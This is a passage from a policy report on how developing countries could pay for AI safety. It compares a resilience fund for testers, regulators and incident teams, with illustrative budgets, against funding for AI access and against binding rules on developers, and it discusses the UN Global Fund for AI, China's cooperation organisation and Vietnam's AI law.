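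The next need is an emergency team. In the chatbot case, the team would switch the tool off, return the clinics to their paper guidelines, save the records and help trace patients who had received bad advice. In a cyberattack, it would isolate computers and restore backups. In Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, cites World Development Report figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. The World Bank counts about 25 low-income countries, so by these figures most have no team.

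A regional team could cover the gap at first, but it could not replace local staff entirely, because someone has to know which clinics use the chatbot and who holds the passwords. Speakers at a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* proposed an international incident-response centre, which could support many national teams, but only where those teams exist.

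Recovery also needs quick money. The ministry would have to pay overtime, transport patients and perhaps hire nurses to check weeks of records, and a normal grant application takes months. The Caribbean's catastrophe insurance facility offers a partial model. It pays governments within about two weeks of a hurricane because it bases the payment on measurements such as wind speed rather than a survey of the damage. AI incidents have no equivalent measurement, so the fund could instead pay a small advance as soon as the regional team confirms a serious incident, and settle the rest after an audit. It should also keep the right to recover money from a supplier found to be at fault, so that public money doesn't pay for a company's mistake.

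Finally, the team would share what it had learned, including from faults caught before they did harm. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) argues that incident monitoring can provide the evidence needed to set, refine and enforce "red lines", the limits beyond which a risk is unacceptable. A ministry may prefer to keep its failures quiet, especially before an election, so the fund could reasonably require recipients to share incident reports, but accept confidential ones.

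### What already exists

Rwanda has made the most concrete offer. Nsengiyumva said the country's National AI Agency was ready to host shared testing for the region and help countries across Africa learn to evaluate advanced systems. Estonia's president, Alar Karis, supported common evaluation methods at the same event. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said African countries needed enough capacity to make meaningful choices about the AI they use, but not necessarily their own frontier models.

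This is still only an offer. A shared centre in Kigali would need a budget, agreements with developers and governments willing to trust it. Trust may be the hardest to obtain. The Democratic Republic of the Congo accuses Rwanda of backing the M23 rebels in its east, and it is hard to imagine Congolese officials sending details of a tax system failure to a Rwandan government agency. A regional board with its own staff could reduce the problem, as could a second African centre. In any case, a country that offers to host a centre should not automatically get to run it.

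Southeast Asian governments agreed in 2025 to set up the ASEAN AI Safety Network through their regional association. ASEAN's members range from Singapore, which has its own AI safety institute, to Laos, one of the world's least developed countries. The network cannot compel developers to do anything, and it cannot easily compel member governments because ASEAN generally works by consensus. But it could arrange for a specialist from Singapore to help a regulator in Laos long before anyone builds a laboratory there. AI-enabled fraud would be an obvious first subject, since Dias identifies it as one of the region's most prevalent AI risks.

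The Global South AI Safety Research Network, by contrast, does research. At its launch, panellists said that safety testing should reflect social and cultural settings, go beyond translation and study harms that emerge when people use a system. Industry representatives conceded that such tests are hard to extend to thousands of languages. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, several organisations promised to contribute to multilingual benchmarks, incident-reporting tools and infrastructure. A fund could pay the network to develop the Chichewa test, but a regulator would still have to decide what score a medical chatbot must reach.

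The UN also supports a network of 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). These centres cooperate on building AI capacity in general. Some might be good places to base testers, which would probably be faster than founding new institutions.

Dias offers less an institution than a method. Her report concerns AI assurance, meaning the process of assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and communicating the result, and it recommends five strategies for developing countries:

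1. Decide what to assess, starting from a national assessment of AI risks.
2. Choose tools that suit the setting, such as evaluations, audits or certification.
3. Build capacity through AI literacy, infrastructure, skills and sustainable funding.
4. Set the criteria for assessment, using a mix of rules, norms and standards.
5. Cooperate with other countries, both richer ones and other developing ones.

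The order is useful for a fund because it puts the risk assessment before the laboratory. According to Dias, Pacific island states are particularly concerned about AI's environmental effects and the treatment of indigenous languages and data, so a testing programme designed for Southeast Asian scams would miss much of what they care about. She also suggests starting with easy work, such as assessing how an organisation manages its AI systems, which needs far less computing power than testing a model. Her evidence includes interviews with 20 practitioners from civil society, assurance firms and academia. These practitioners know the practical obstacles well, but a fund would also need to ask regulators what they lack.

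### Who qualifies and who decides

Income is the simplest test of eligibility, but it is a poor measure of exposure. An income limit would exclude Barbados, the host of the Bridgetown summit, which the World Bank classes as high-income but which has fewer than 300,000 people to recruit specialists from. Heavy use of AI would also be a poor measure on its own. According to figures Dias cites, India and Brazil rank second and third in the world for visits to ChatGPT, yet India has its own AI safety institute and a very large supply of engineers.

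A better measure would combine how much a country could lose with how little it can do about it. The fund would assess the first by counting essential services that depend on AI or are open to AI-assisted attack. It could assess the second by checking whether the country has a response team that answers the telephone, a regulator with technical staff and access to a test laboratory. These indicators are crude but fairly easy to verify. They also create a perverse incentive, because a government that builds a good response team would score as less exposed and lose its grant. The fund would therefore have to reduce support gradually, and probably never stop paying for shared services.

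A country with few digital services would score low on the first part, even if it were very poor. That may be right for this fund, because such a country probably needs electricity and internet access, which other budgets cover, more than an AI regulator.

Donors and recipients would need to share control. The Green Climate Fund gives developed and developing countries 12 board seats each, and an AI fund could do the same, perhaps with separate seats for technical experts. Equal seats would make it harder for one donor to select the tests or favour its own companies, though donors would still have influence because they could decline to contribute again.

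The board would also need to set some conditions for grants. It could fairly ask a government to name a contact point, publish its accounts and share incident reports. Another condition should protect citizens, because a government can use the same monitoring equipment to detect intruders and to watch its critics. An authoritarian state may therefore be an unsafe recipient of a monitoring centre, even if it is badly exposed to AI. For such a country, the fund could pay for regional help and hospital backups but not surveillance tools.

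### Keeping evaluators independent

A test centre could come under pressure from the donors who finance it, the government that hosts it and the developers whose models it tests. A centre that takes less money from one source often has to rely more on another, so no arrangement makes its evaluators entirely independent.

Companies can help pay for inspections without controlling the result. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865. It grew into the TÜV system, which now certifies vehicles and much else. When many owners share the cost, an inspector has less to fear from displeasing any one of them. But boiler owners had a strong interest in honest inspection because an explosion would damage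 their own businesses, whereas an AI developer has much less to lose from a failure in a Malawian clinic.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content, is a closer comparison. According to an article in Just Security, the board's funding has not compromised its independence. Its recommendations are not binding, but the board tracks how Meta responds to them and publishes the results. A test centre could easily do the same by publishing a list of the faults it had reported and whether the developer had fixed them.

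Another proposal, from panellists in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, is a marketplace of independent private verifiers that certify AI systems under government licence. The panellists acknowledged that audits are expensive and that companies have little economic reason to buy them. If developers choose and pay their own verifiers, the strictest verifier may also get the least business. The fund could avoid this by assigning a verifier to each system and paying for the work itself, regardless of who contributed the money.

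The centre would also be more independent if it had a budget fixed for five years, published its methods and stopped staff from moving straight to a company whose models they had tested. But it would still have a reason to soften its findings if a developer could withdraw its model after an awkward result, regardless of who pays the centre's salaries. The evaluators could be fully independent only if developers had to provide access by law or as a condition of sale.

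### An illustrative budget

The cost depends mainly on how many test centres the fund builds. The illustrative budget below covers 40 exposed states and compares four regional centres, each serving ten states, with a separate centre for every state.

The budgets of two existing institutes serve as low and high estimates of a centre's cost. The US government's main AI testing agency has an annual budget of $15 million and Britain's AI Security Institute has nearly $90 million, according to the Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. The other figures are assumptions. Each state would receive $0.6 million for its regulator, enough for eight posts at $50,000 each and $0.2 million for training and legal help. It would also receive $1 million for incident response, half for ten staff and half for equipment, exercises and software. A common reserve of $20 million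 would pay for recovery.

| Yearly cost | Four regional centres | Forty national centres |
|---|---|---|
| Test centres at $15 million each | $60 million | $600 million |
| Regulators, 40 at $0.6 million | $24 million | $24 million |
| Response teams, 40 at $1 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Recovery reserve | $20 million | $20 million |
| **Total** | **$144 million** | **$684 million** |
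| **Total with centres at $90 million each** | **$444 million** | **$3,684 million** |

The totals exclude the cost of administering the fund. At the lower price, national centres would cost $540 million a year more than regional ones, enough to pay for all 40 response teams for more than 13 years. National centres would take 88% of the budget, compared with 42% for regional centres. The national option would remain far more expensive even if the assumed figures were badly wrong. If the regulators, teams and reserve cost twice as much, both totals would rise by $84 million, and the total with national centres would still be more than three times the total with regional ones.

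The cost of a centre is much less certain. Delo cites the American budget as a sign that Washington spends too little on testing, so $15 million may be too low for a centre that examines frontier models in depth. But the British institute does a lot of original research that a centre in Kigali or Bridgetown would not need to repeat. Salaries would be lower there, though computing time would cost about as much as anywhere else. The lower figure seems closer for centres that mainly test local uses and rely on other institutes for weapons tests.

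Some governments will want a national laboratory anyway, because it brings jobs and prestige and keeps sensitive information at home. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* argues that AI safety institutes should be nodes in an international network rather than isolated national projects, and a node can be very small. The fund could give each state a five-person testing unit for about $0.4 million a year, including access to models, and keep the expensive equipment in the four regional centres. This would raise the lower total from $144 million to $160 million. Small units would also be easier to staff. Forty full laboratories would compete for the same few experienced evaluators, and many would probably find nobody to run tests on their equipment.

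## The case for paying for access to AI first

Even a cheap, well-run resilience fund might buy the wrong things. Many governments in the Global South prioritize computing power, data, skills and AI models they can adapt. A fund for testers, regulators and response teams would spend scarce aid on donors' concerns instead.

The cheaper budget above, with four regional test centres, comes to $3.6 million a year for each of its 40 states. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, each state's share would rent about 137 advanced AI processors all year. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) cites an undated figure from the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill that researchers and developers in the whole of Africa have fewer than 1,000 such processors available. The count presumably leaves out processors that Africans rent abroad. But even if the true number were several times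 higher, it would be a small fraction of the number in the largest American data centres, which hold well over 100,000 each.

Supporters of access can also argue that safety work depends on it. A regulator hires from the local supply of engineers, so a country that trains few will struggle to fill its posts even with a generous grant. A government will also struggle to decide what to test if it has not decided what it wants AI for. In 2024, 59% of UN member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, according to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

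Aishwarya Narayanan, a trade policy analyst in New Delhi, and Danish, a programme officer at the South Centre, argued for access to AI in a policy brief that the centre published in May 2026. They write in their own names, not for the centre's member states. They call access "the fundamental issue" for fair global governance and want every theme of the UN's Global Dialogue to include finance for infrastructure. They say the G77, the developing countries' negotiating group at the UN, took a similar position in January, when it stressed the lack of digital infrastructure, connectivity and skills.

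Most of Narayanan and Danish's evidence is about the price of data centres. Construction in the Asia-Pacific region costs $5–6 million per megawatt at the lower end, and by one estimate Africa pays 10–20% more than the global average. Electricity is expensive in many poor countries, and parts need servicing more often in harsh tropical climates, which can push maintenance costs 15–25% above those in temperate regions. Narayanan and Danish conclude that developing countries need outside money to build data centres.

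These figures show that data centres are expensive, but not that they are the best purchase. If a data centre costs more to run in a hot country with expensive power, that is also a reason to rent computing power from a cooler country. Renting means paying in foreign currency and relying on a foreign supplier that can cut off access. But adapting an existing model to Chichewa takes far less computing power than training one from scratch, and a government could rent that much for a few months.

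### The UN's Global Fund for AI

The main plan for paying for access is the UN's proposed Global Fund for AI. The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which the UN created in 2023, recommended the fund in September 2024. The body's 39 members included technology executives, officials and academics, according to *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech* (Slodkowski, 2026). They wanted the fund "to put a floor under the AI divide", meaning that every region should have countries able to understand what AI could do for them, adapt models to local needs and join international projects. They found that no existing fund had the scale or mandate for this. The UN's own pooled funds had little AI expertise and did not always pay governments directly.

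Governments then asked António Guterres for ways to finance such work without compulsory contributions. He answered in July 2025 with the United Nations report on voluntary financing (A/79/966), which sorts countries into five tiers. Those in tier 0 have unreliable electricity and internet connections, almost no structured data and usually no AI strategy, while those in tier 4 build their own large models. The report's proposed fund would concentrate on tier 0, with some help for tier 1, and give each country a "minimum irreducible" capacity in skills, computing, data and models, along with a national strategy and a part in international cooperation.

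Guterres suggested an initial $1–3 billion, which would move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. He also said that separate national and regional funds would not be enough, because even if the African AI fund announced in 2025 reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still receive nothing.

Grants from governments and foundations would provide most of the money. Guterres added several less common sources. The most original is a contribution from technology platforms of perhaps 0.01–0.05% of the value of their transactions. He compared it to the airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. Raising $1 billion this way would require contributions on transactions worth $2–10 trillion. The comparison also makes the contribution look more dependable than it is, because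 governments that adopted the ticket charge made passengers pay it, whereas the platforms could stop at any time. Guterres hoped for similar small donations from cryptocurrency exchanges.

Bonds would let the fund spend donors' money before it arrives. Donor governments would make legally binding pledges to pay over many years, and investors would buy bonds backed by those pledges. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, nearly doubled its funding in its first five years of using such bonds. This method suits vaccines well because a child vaccinated this year gains more than one vaccinated in ten years. It might also suit training and language data. It suits processors less well because they would be obsolete long before the donors had finished paying for them.

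In a debt swap, a creditor would cancel part of a country's debt and the country would spend the same amount on AI. This helps a government that was making its payments, but one that had already stopped would take on a new spending commitment and gain no cash. The remaining options include loans from development banks alongside the fund's grants, and services in kind, such as computing time that companies would supply at cost or below the market price in return for access to new markets and talent.

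In New Delhi in February 2026, at the first of the international AI summits held in the Global South, Guterres set a target of $3 billion, the top of his range. He called it less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*. That is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion, of which there are a few. Shared equally among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, the money would give each only about $33 million. At the brief's lower prices, that is enough to build a six-megawatt data centre, with nothing left for processors or staff.

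No government, company or foundation appears to have publicly pledged anything to the fund since. In Shanghai in July, Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for it, according to *UN chief urges inclusive global governance for AI* (Berker, 2026). In Bridgetown in late November, he still described it as something he had proposed, WAM reported. The United States would be an obvious donor, but it is unlikely to contribute because it has slashed its funding for the UN, as Slodkowski notes.

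Donors have been more generous with money they control themselves. The Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion in September 2026 to widen access to AI, according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1.2b* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. The United Arab Emirates launched a $1 billion initiative for AI in Africa in November 2025. A year later it was deploying just over 10% of the money, an official from the Abu Dhabi Exports Office said in Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). That office finances Emirati exporters and can lend to governments that buy from them. An African ministry may get a useful data centre this way, but probably one that an Emirati company wanted to sell. Money for access can therefore follow the donor's priorities as closely as money for safety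 does.

### How much of the plan concerns safety

Very little of the 2025 plan concerns safety. Guterres wanted the fund to give legislators, regulators and officials the knowledge to write good laws and guidelines, and to support "safe experimentation" with AI. He set nothing aside for independent evaluation or incident response, and he did not divide the money by purpose, so nobody can calculate a share for safety. In New Delhi he listed skills, data, affordable computing power and inclusive ecosystems.

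By the time he spoke in Bridgetown, where the subject was AI safety, he was presenting the fund as a way for countries to test systems in local conditions. The summer's incidents may have changed his mind, or he may have changed his emphasis to suit the audience. An exposed state that hopes the Global Fund will pay for its testers has only a line in a speech to rely on, not a budget.

### Trading access for safety

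Some researchers would offer countries a share of AI's gains in return for cooperating on safety. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines benefit sharing more broadly, as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits. The paper gives three reasons for it. Benefit sharing could help poor countries grow, let them shape their own technology, or serve the interests of the states that host frontier developers. Only the third involves a trade, because those states could tie access to compliance with safety protocols.

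*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI governance initiative, defines benefit sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The framework combines redistribution of economic gains, transfer of technology and skills, and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

The richer side could give resources for building AI, such as computing power, data and specialists. It could give access to finished systems, or a share of the profits or tax revenue. The poorer side would accept common safety standards, protect shared technology from theft and perhaps help to enforce export controls on AI chips. The frontier states would gain partners and markets, and criminal groups would have fewer places to run a powerful model unobserved. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 rests on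 a similar exchange, in which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

Dennis and colleagues point out that people in most countries can already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and that market forces may spread AI's benefits without any agreement. A government will not accept new safety obligations in return for access to AI that its citizens already buy. It might accept them in return for something scarce, such as large amounts of computing power or models that developers release to only a few customers. But developers restrict some of those models because they are dangerous.

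The risk depends on what the parties share. Sharing profits from AI gives nobody a new way to attack a hospital. A developer that provides a model over the internet can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, and a skilled user can remove the safeguards. Computing power is harder to classify, since the same processors can screen X-rays or search for weaknesses in a bank's software. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting at once with low-risk help, such as basic digital infrastructure and applications for development goals. That is sensible, but donors would be giving away the help that is easiest to share before bargaining over safety had begun.

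They also warn that a powerful state could use access to pressure a weaker one into policies against its interests, and that this threat grows as the weaker state depends more on the technology. If Malawi's clinics relied on a subsidised American model, its government would find it hard to refuse a demand on an unrelated subject, such as a vote at the UN. A safety agreement that made access conditional would need a neutral body, rather than the supplier, to decide who had broken the terms.

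Finally, the states that host the developers have to want the trade. Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September that his government would take no part in a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). But his officials have argued that access to American AI abroad would counter adversaries' influence in emerging markets, according to Dennis and colleagues. A government with that motive wants customers quickly, and safety conditions would slow sales.

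### What China offers

China has moved faster than the UN. It proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the signatories. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Belarus, Serbia and ten African states. Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). That brings the total to at least 36, well above the Call for Control's total of about 21.

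The appeal of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization to developing countries is access to AI. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, described it as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a telecommunications body of former Soviet states, lists wider access to AI technologies and services and the promotion of safe, ethical AI among the organization's objectives. China also promised the world high-performance open-source models the same week, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026).

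The new organisation seems to attach no safety duties to any of this. The foreign ministry says members want AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", but its account mentions no duty to test a model, report an incident or accept an inspection, and no sum of money. When China first proposed the organisation, the diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Those guidelines could become duties later, but an organisation that admits any willing government will find it hard to make them strict.

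Running a free model also costs money. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Even when compressed, a model of that size takes up more than a terabyte of memory, so a university in Togo would need to buy a cluster of expensive processors or rent access to one. Smaller open models are much more practical for most poor countries.

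Even so, the offer makes the Western bargain less attractive. If a government can download a capable Chinese model without promising anything, an American or European model that comes with reporting duties has to be clearly better or cheaper to compete. But countries do not have to choose a side. Kazakhstan signed both the Call for Control and the Shanghai agreement, and China has nominated a centre for the UN's capacity-building network, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

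### Where the two kinds of spending overlap, and where they compete

Access and safety overlap most in language. Leading speech-recognition systems make errors less than 6% of the time in English and more than 60% in Yoruba, according to Gates Foundation figures in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026). A Nigerian team that recorded and transcribed thousands of hours of Yoruba could use the recordings to improve a system and to test it. The team would have to keep some recordings secret, because a system trained on the test material would get an inflated score. Doing this costs almost nothing extra if planned from the start, but it is very hard once all the recordings are online.

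Some donors and companies already treat access and safety as a single task. An Emirati white paper cited in the same article recommends that philanthropists fund independent evaluation alongside local-language data and shared infrastructure. At the New Delhi summit, frontier developers committed to stronger testing across languages and cultures, according to Narayanan and Danish. Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and models and be able to audit the systems it uses.

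Skills overlap too, since an engineer who can adapt a model to Swahili already has most of the skills needed to test one. Computing power matters less for testing a commercial chatbot, which evaluators can reach over a paid connection, but they have to run an open model themselves to examine it thoroughly. As a country relies more on free Chinese models, its testers will therefore need more processors of their own. It will also need more testers, because no developer monitors how people use a downloaded copy.

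In the short run, though, start-ups and regulators would compete for the same few engineers. A grant that helps ten start-ups in Lilongwe also gives Malawi's best engineers better-paid alternatives to working for the regulator. The shortage should ease as universities train more engineers, but that takes years. An access programme could help by paying for scholarships whose holders spend two or three years in public service.

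Sharing institutions is riskier than sharing staff. Guterres's 2025 report recommends a national AI centre that would manage shared resources, train people and represent the country on international standards. Adding safety testing to its tasks, which might appeal especially to small states, would create a conflict of interest, because an office whose budget depends on the spread of AI has a reason to overlook AI's faults. The United States had this problem with its Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. The centre could lend its processors and engineers to a regulator, as long as it had no say over what the regulator published.

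Incident response overlaps least with access. A new data centre doesn't help a clinic whose chatbot has started giving dangerous advice, and it gives attackers another target. Guterres suggested that the Global Fund could have a time limit and close once it met its goals. That suits buying equipment and training a first group of engineers, but a response team needs salaries every year for as long as the country uses computers. The case for paying for access first is therefore strong when the alternative is building test laboratories in countries with nobody to staff them, and much weaker when the alternative is paying for an incident response team.

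The choice between AI access and resilience is harder when the fund is smaller. A Global Fund with $3 billion over four years could spend $750 million a year, and the cheaper resilience budget would take 19% of that. With $1 billion it could spend $250 million a year, and the same budget would take 58%. The larger fund could give a government both its engineers and its emergency team, but under the smaller one a government could reasonably ask why more than half of a fund for AI access was going to testers, inspectors and emergency staff.

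## The case for binding the developers and not waiting for a fund

Governments could also make the companies that build and sell AI pay for its safety, without relying on either fund. A parliament needs no donor's approval to pass such a rule, whereas the Global Fund for AI still has no public pledges.

Developers can also do much of the work more cheaply than anyone else. A developer that sells one model in 150 countries can spread the cost of a weapons test over all its customers, so Malawi's share would be tiny. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that can be verified and independently audited. Voluntary promises are much weaker. The accord that technology executives signed at the White House in September 2026 leaves audits to the companies' own boards (Görgen,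 2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*). It gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions, so a regulator in Lilongwe would learn nothing from it.

The saving depends on careful drafting. The supplier of the chatbot for Malawi's clinics is a small company in Blantyre that uses an American developer's model. A law that required weapons tests and full technical records from "the supplier" could bankrupt the local company while requiring nothing of the developer. A better law would make the developer give the Blantyre company its test results and the model's known faults, and make the company test only what it had added. Even then, the company would probably pass the cost of its Chichewa tests on to the health ministry.

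Tight budgets strengthen the case for rules. In *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, a post for the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, Grigorian (2026) argues that high public debt leaves many governments little room for costly AI industrial policies. He recommends that they improve governance and create conditions in which businesses can use AI productively. He is criticising state spending on AI, not donor grants for safety, so his argument doesn't count against a resilience fund. It does favour low-cost reforms, which could include a short AI law if it didn't deter the businesses he wants to encourage.

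### Whether safety rules help adoption

Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, that safety rules attract businesses. People rarely understand how a new technology works, so they adopt it when they trust it to work without harming them. Investors look for clear and stable rules. Their main example is M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile-money service, whose institutional backing and strong security reassured its users. They also cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated, as a warning of what can happen when a country imports a technology without enough attention to local risks.

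M-PESA supports only part of the argument. Security and supervision helped people trust the service, but Kenya's central bank let it start in 2007 without a dedicated law, and parliament passed a payments law only in 2011. Bataan is better evidence for checking local conditions early, because the Philippines had to pay for the plant anyway. Neither case shows how an AI law affects adoption. Wiaterek and colleagues also say that public trust in AI is already high in these countries, which leaves less for new rules to add. A bad failure in a hospital could destroy that trust quickly, though. They do not oppose outside money, and they want governments to build their own capacity for safety work.

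### Conditions for entering a joint market

A small country would have more influence over developers if it acted with others. *The Essential Convergence* (2026), by the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group, proposes a global compact on extreme AI risks. Its recommendations include common safety standards, testing of frontier models before deployment and incident reports within 72 hours, according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report, Calls For Global Rules* (2026). Three days is reasonable for a full report to a government, but much too long to wait before warning a clinic that its chatbot is giving dangerous advice.

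Greminger (2026), speaking at the launch in Geneva, called the compact "a rather light form of regulation". States would agree on what counts as an extreme risk, on minimum safeguards and on how to respond together. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) says the think tank found that the United States, China, the European Union, India, Brazil, South Africa and others were adopting increasingly complementary approaches to the worst risks. That makes agreement on the content of a standard more plausible, but it doesn't give a developer a reason to comply if its own government stays out.

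Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr suggested in a Project Syndicate commentary that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on agreed safety requirements, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent audits. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises the commentary.

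The members would first have to agree on one set of tests and on whose audits they accept. Each would then write the same condition into its own law. A developer would go through one audit and show the result to every member. If it refused, all the members would have to close their markets to it, because a member that stayed open could attract the business the others had turned away.

Common rules matter more to small countries than to large ones. Suppose a developer earns $300,000 a year in a small country before compliance costs, and following that country's rules costs $2 million a year, so the developer will leave. If ten such countries each write different rules, the developer would spend $20 million a year to earn $3 million, and it will leave all ten. If they share one set of rules and one audit, the cost stays near $2 million and the developer has a reason to stay. These figures are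 invented, but the reasoning holds whenever most of the cost of compliance is fixed.

The countries on LaForge and Orr's list have yet to show that they would act together. India, Japan and Brazil did not sign the Call for Control at its launch, although PYMNTS reports that more than 30 political leaders had endorsed what appears to be the same appeal by late October. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that joint efforts by middle powers "remain modest" and protect choice and bargaining power without confronting either superpower. Shutting an American developer out of a dozen markets would go against this advice because it would confront the United States.

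Leicht raises a more basic objection in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He wants safety advocates in these countries to focus on national interests instead of global governance. *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers?*, a summary of his argument, warns that advocates lose influence if they support domestic regulation that sacrifices their country's interests for the greater good. This objection is fairly strong when a country would have to give up a useful model to enforce a weapons test, since everyone else shares the benefit. It is much weaker against a rule that a medical chatbot must work in the patients' language.

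### Whether developers would leave

A developer loses little by leaving a single small market, but companies sometimes leave, or threaten to leave, large ones too. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy in 2023 after an order from the data protection authority, and restored it about four weeks later with new privacy controls. Meta told a Nigerian court in 2025 that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram there after regulators imposed fines of about $290 million, but both services stayed. Italy is in the EU and Nigeria has more than 200 million people, so neither case is strong evidence of how Malawi would fare.

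A small country's safest demand is for something the developer already produces. A developer that has evaluated its model for the EU or published a safety framework in California can, at almost no cost, send Malawi a copy of any report it is allowed to share, so it would have little reason to leave even a tiny market over the request. Malawi would then depend on how strictly other jurisdictions apply their laws, and would receive reports with little detail if California accepted them. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expect California's choices in implementing its frontier AI law to affect AI governance around the world.

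Governments can also bargain as customers, which requires no new law. Public procurement in low- and middle-income countries is about $5.4 trillion a year, or 13% of their GDP, according to the Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*. This figure overstates their leverage over AI developers, because AI products make up a small share of it and it appears to include China's spending. Officials also worry about how to judge the quality of what they buy.

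Foreign governments complicate the bargain. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies, and a small country that exports clothes or coffee would have to take that threat seriously. But a country can also lose access to AI without regulating anything. For 18 days in June 2026, two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide because of the US government (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). A hospital therefore needs a backup for its AI system whether or not its government passes an AI law.

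Conditions on market access hardly affect open models. If a clinic downloads a free Chinese model, there may be no contract to refuse or sale to block. The duty to check the model then falls on the clinic, or on the local company that adapted it.

### Vietnam's AI law

One country can regulate AI without a coalition, as Vietnam has done. Its AI law took effect on 1 March 2026, less than three months after the National Assembly passed it. *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (Kashyap, 2026) explains that the law sorts AI systems by the harm they can do and sets stricter requirements for the riskier ones. Laws of this kind require documentation, testing, monitoring and human oversight. The supplier does most of the documentation, but much of the monitoring and oversight has to happen in the bank or hospital that uses the system.

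Two days before the law took effect, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked for an 18-month moratorium, saying companies needed more time to comply. Vietnam went ahead, but the law already gave existing systems time to adapt. Most have 12 months, until 1 March 2027. Those in healthcare, education and finance, where a mistake can do some of the worst damage, have until 1 September 2027, the same 18 months the industry had wanted for everyone.

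The delay is less dangerous than it sounds because banks and hospitals still have to obey consumer protection, data protection and licensing laws. Regulators can also have good reasons to postpone some duties. The EU deferred part of its own law because the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready. Kashyap would accept delays as long as institutions already had to obtain test records from their suppliers and take responsibility when a system changed or failed.

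The law requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to keep a contact point in Vietnam. If a system needs a certificate before use, its provider must also have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. A company in California can still ignore the Vietnamese regulator, but the regulator can hold a Vietnamese hospital that bought the company's system responsible for checking what it uses.

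Kashyap wants each institution to hold the supplier's account of what the model is for, where it fails and how the supplier tested it. The institution should also run its own tests in the languages its customers use. Its contract should require the supplier to give advance notice of updates, report incidents promptly and cooperate with inspectors, and should let the institution suspend the system. If a supplier refuses to disclose what it knows, the institution should test more, use the system for fewer purposes or do without it. This sanction is useful to a small state because it doesn't depend on collecting a fine in California.

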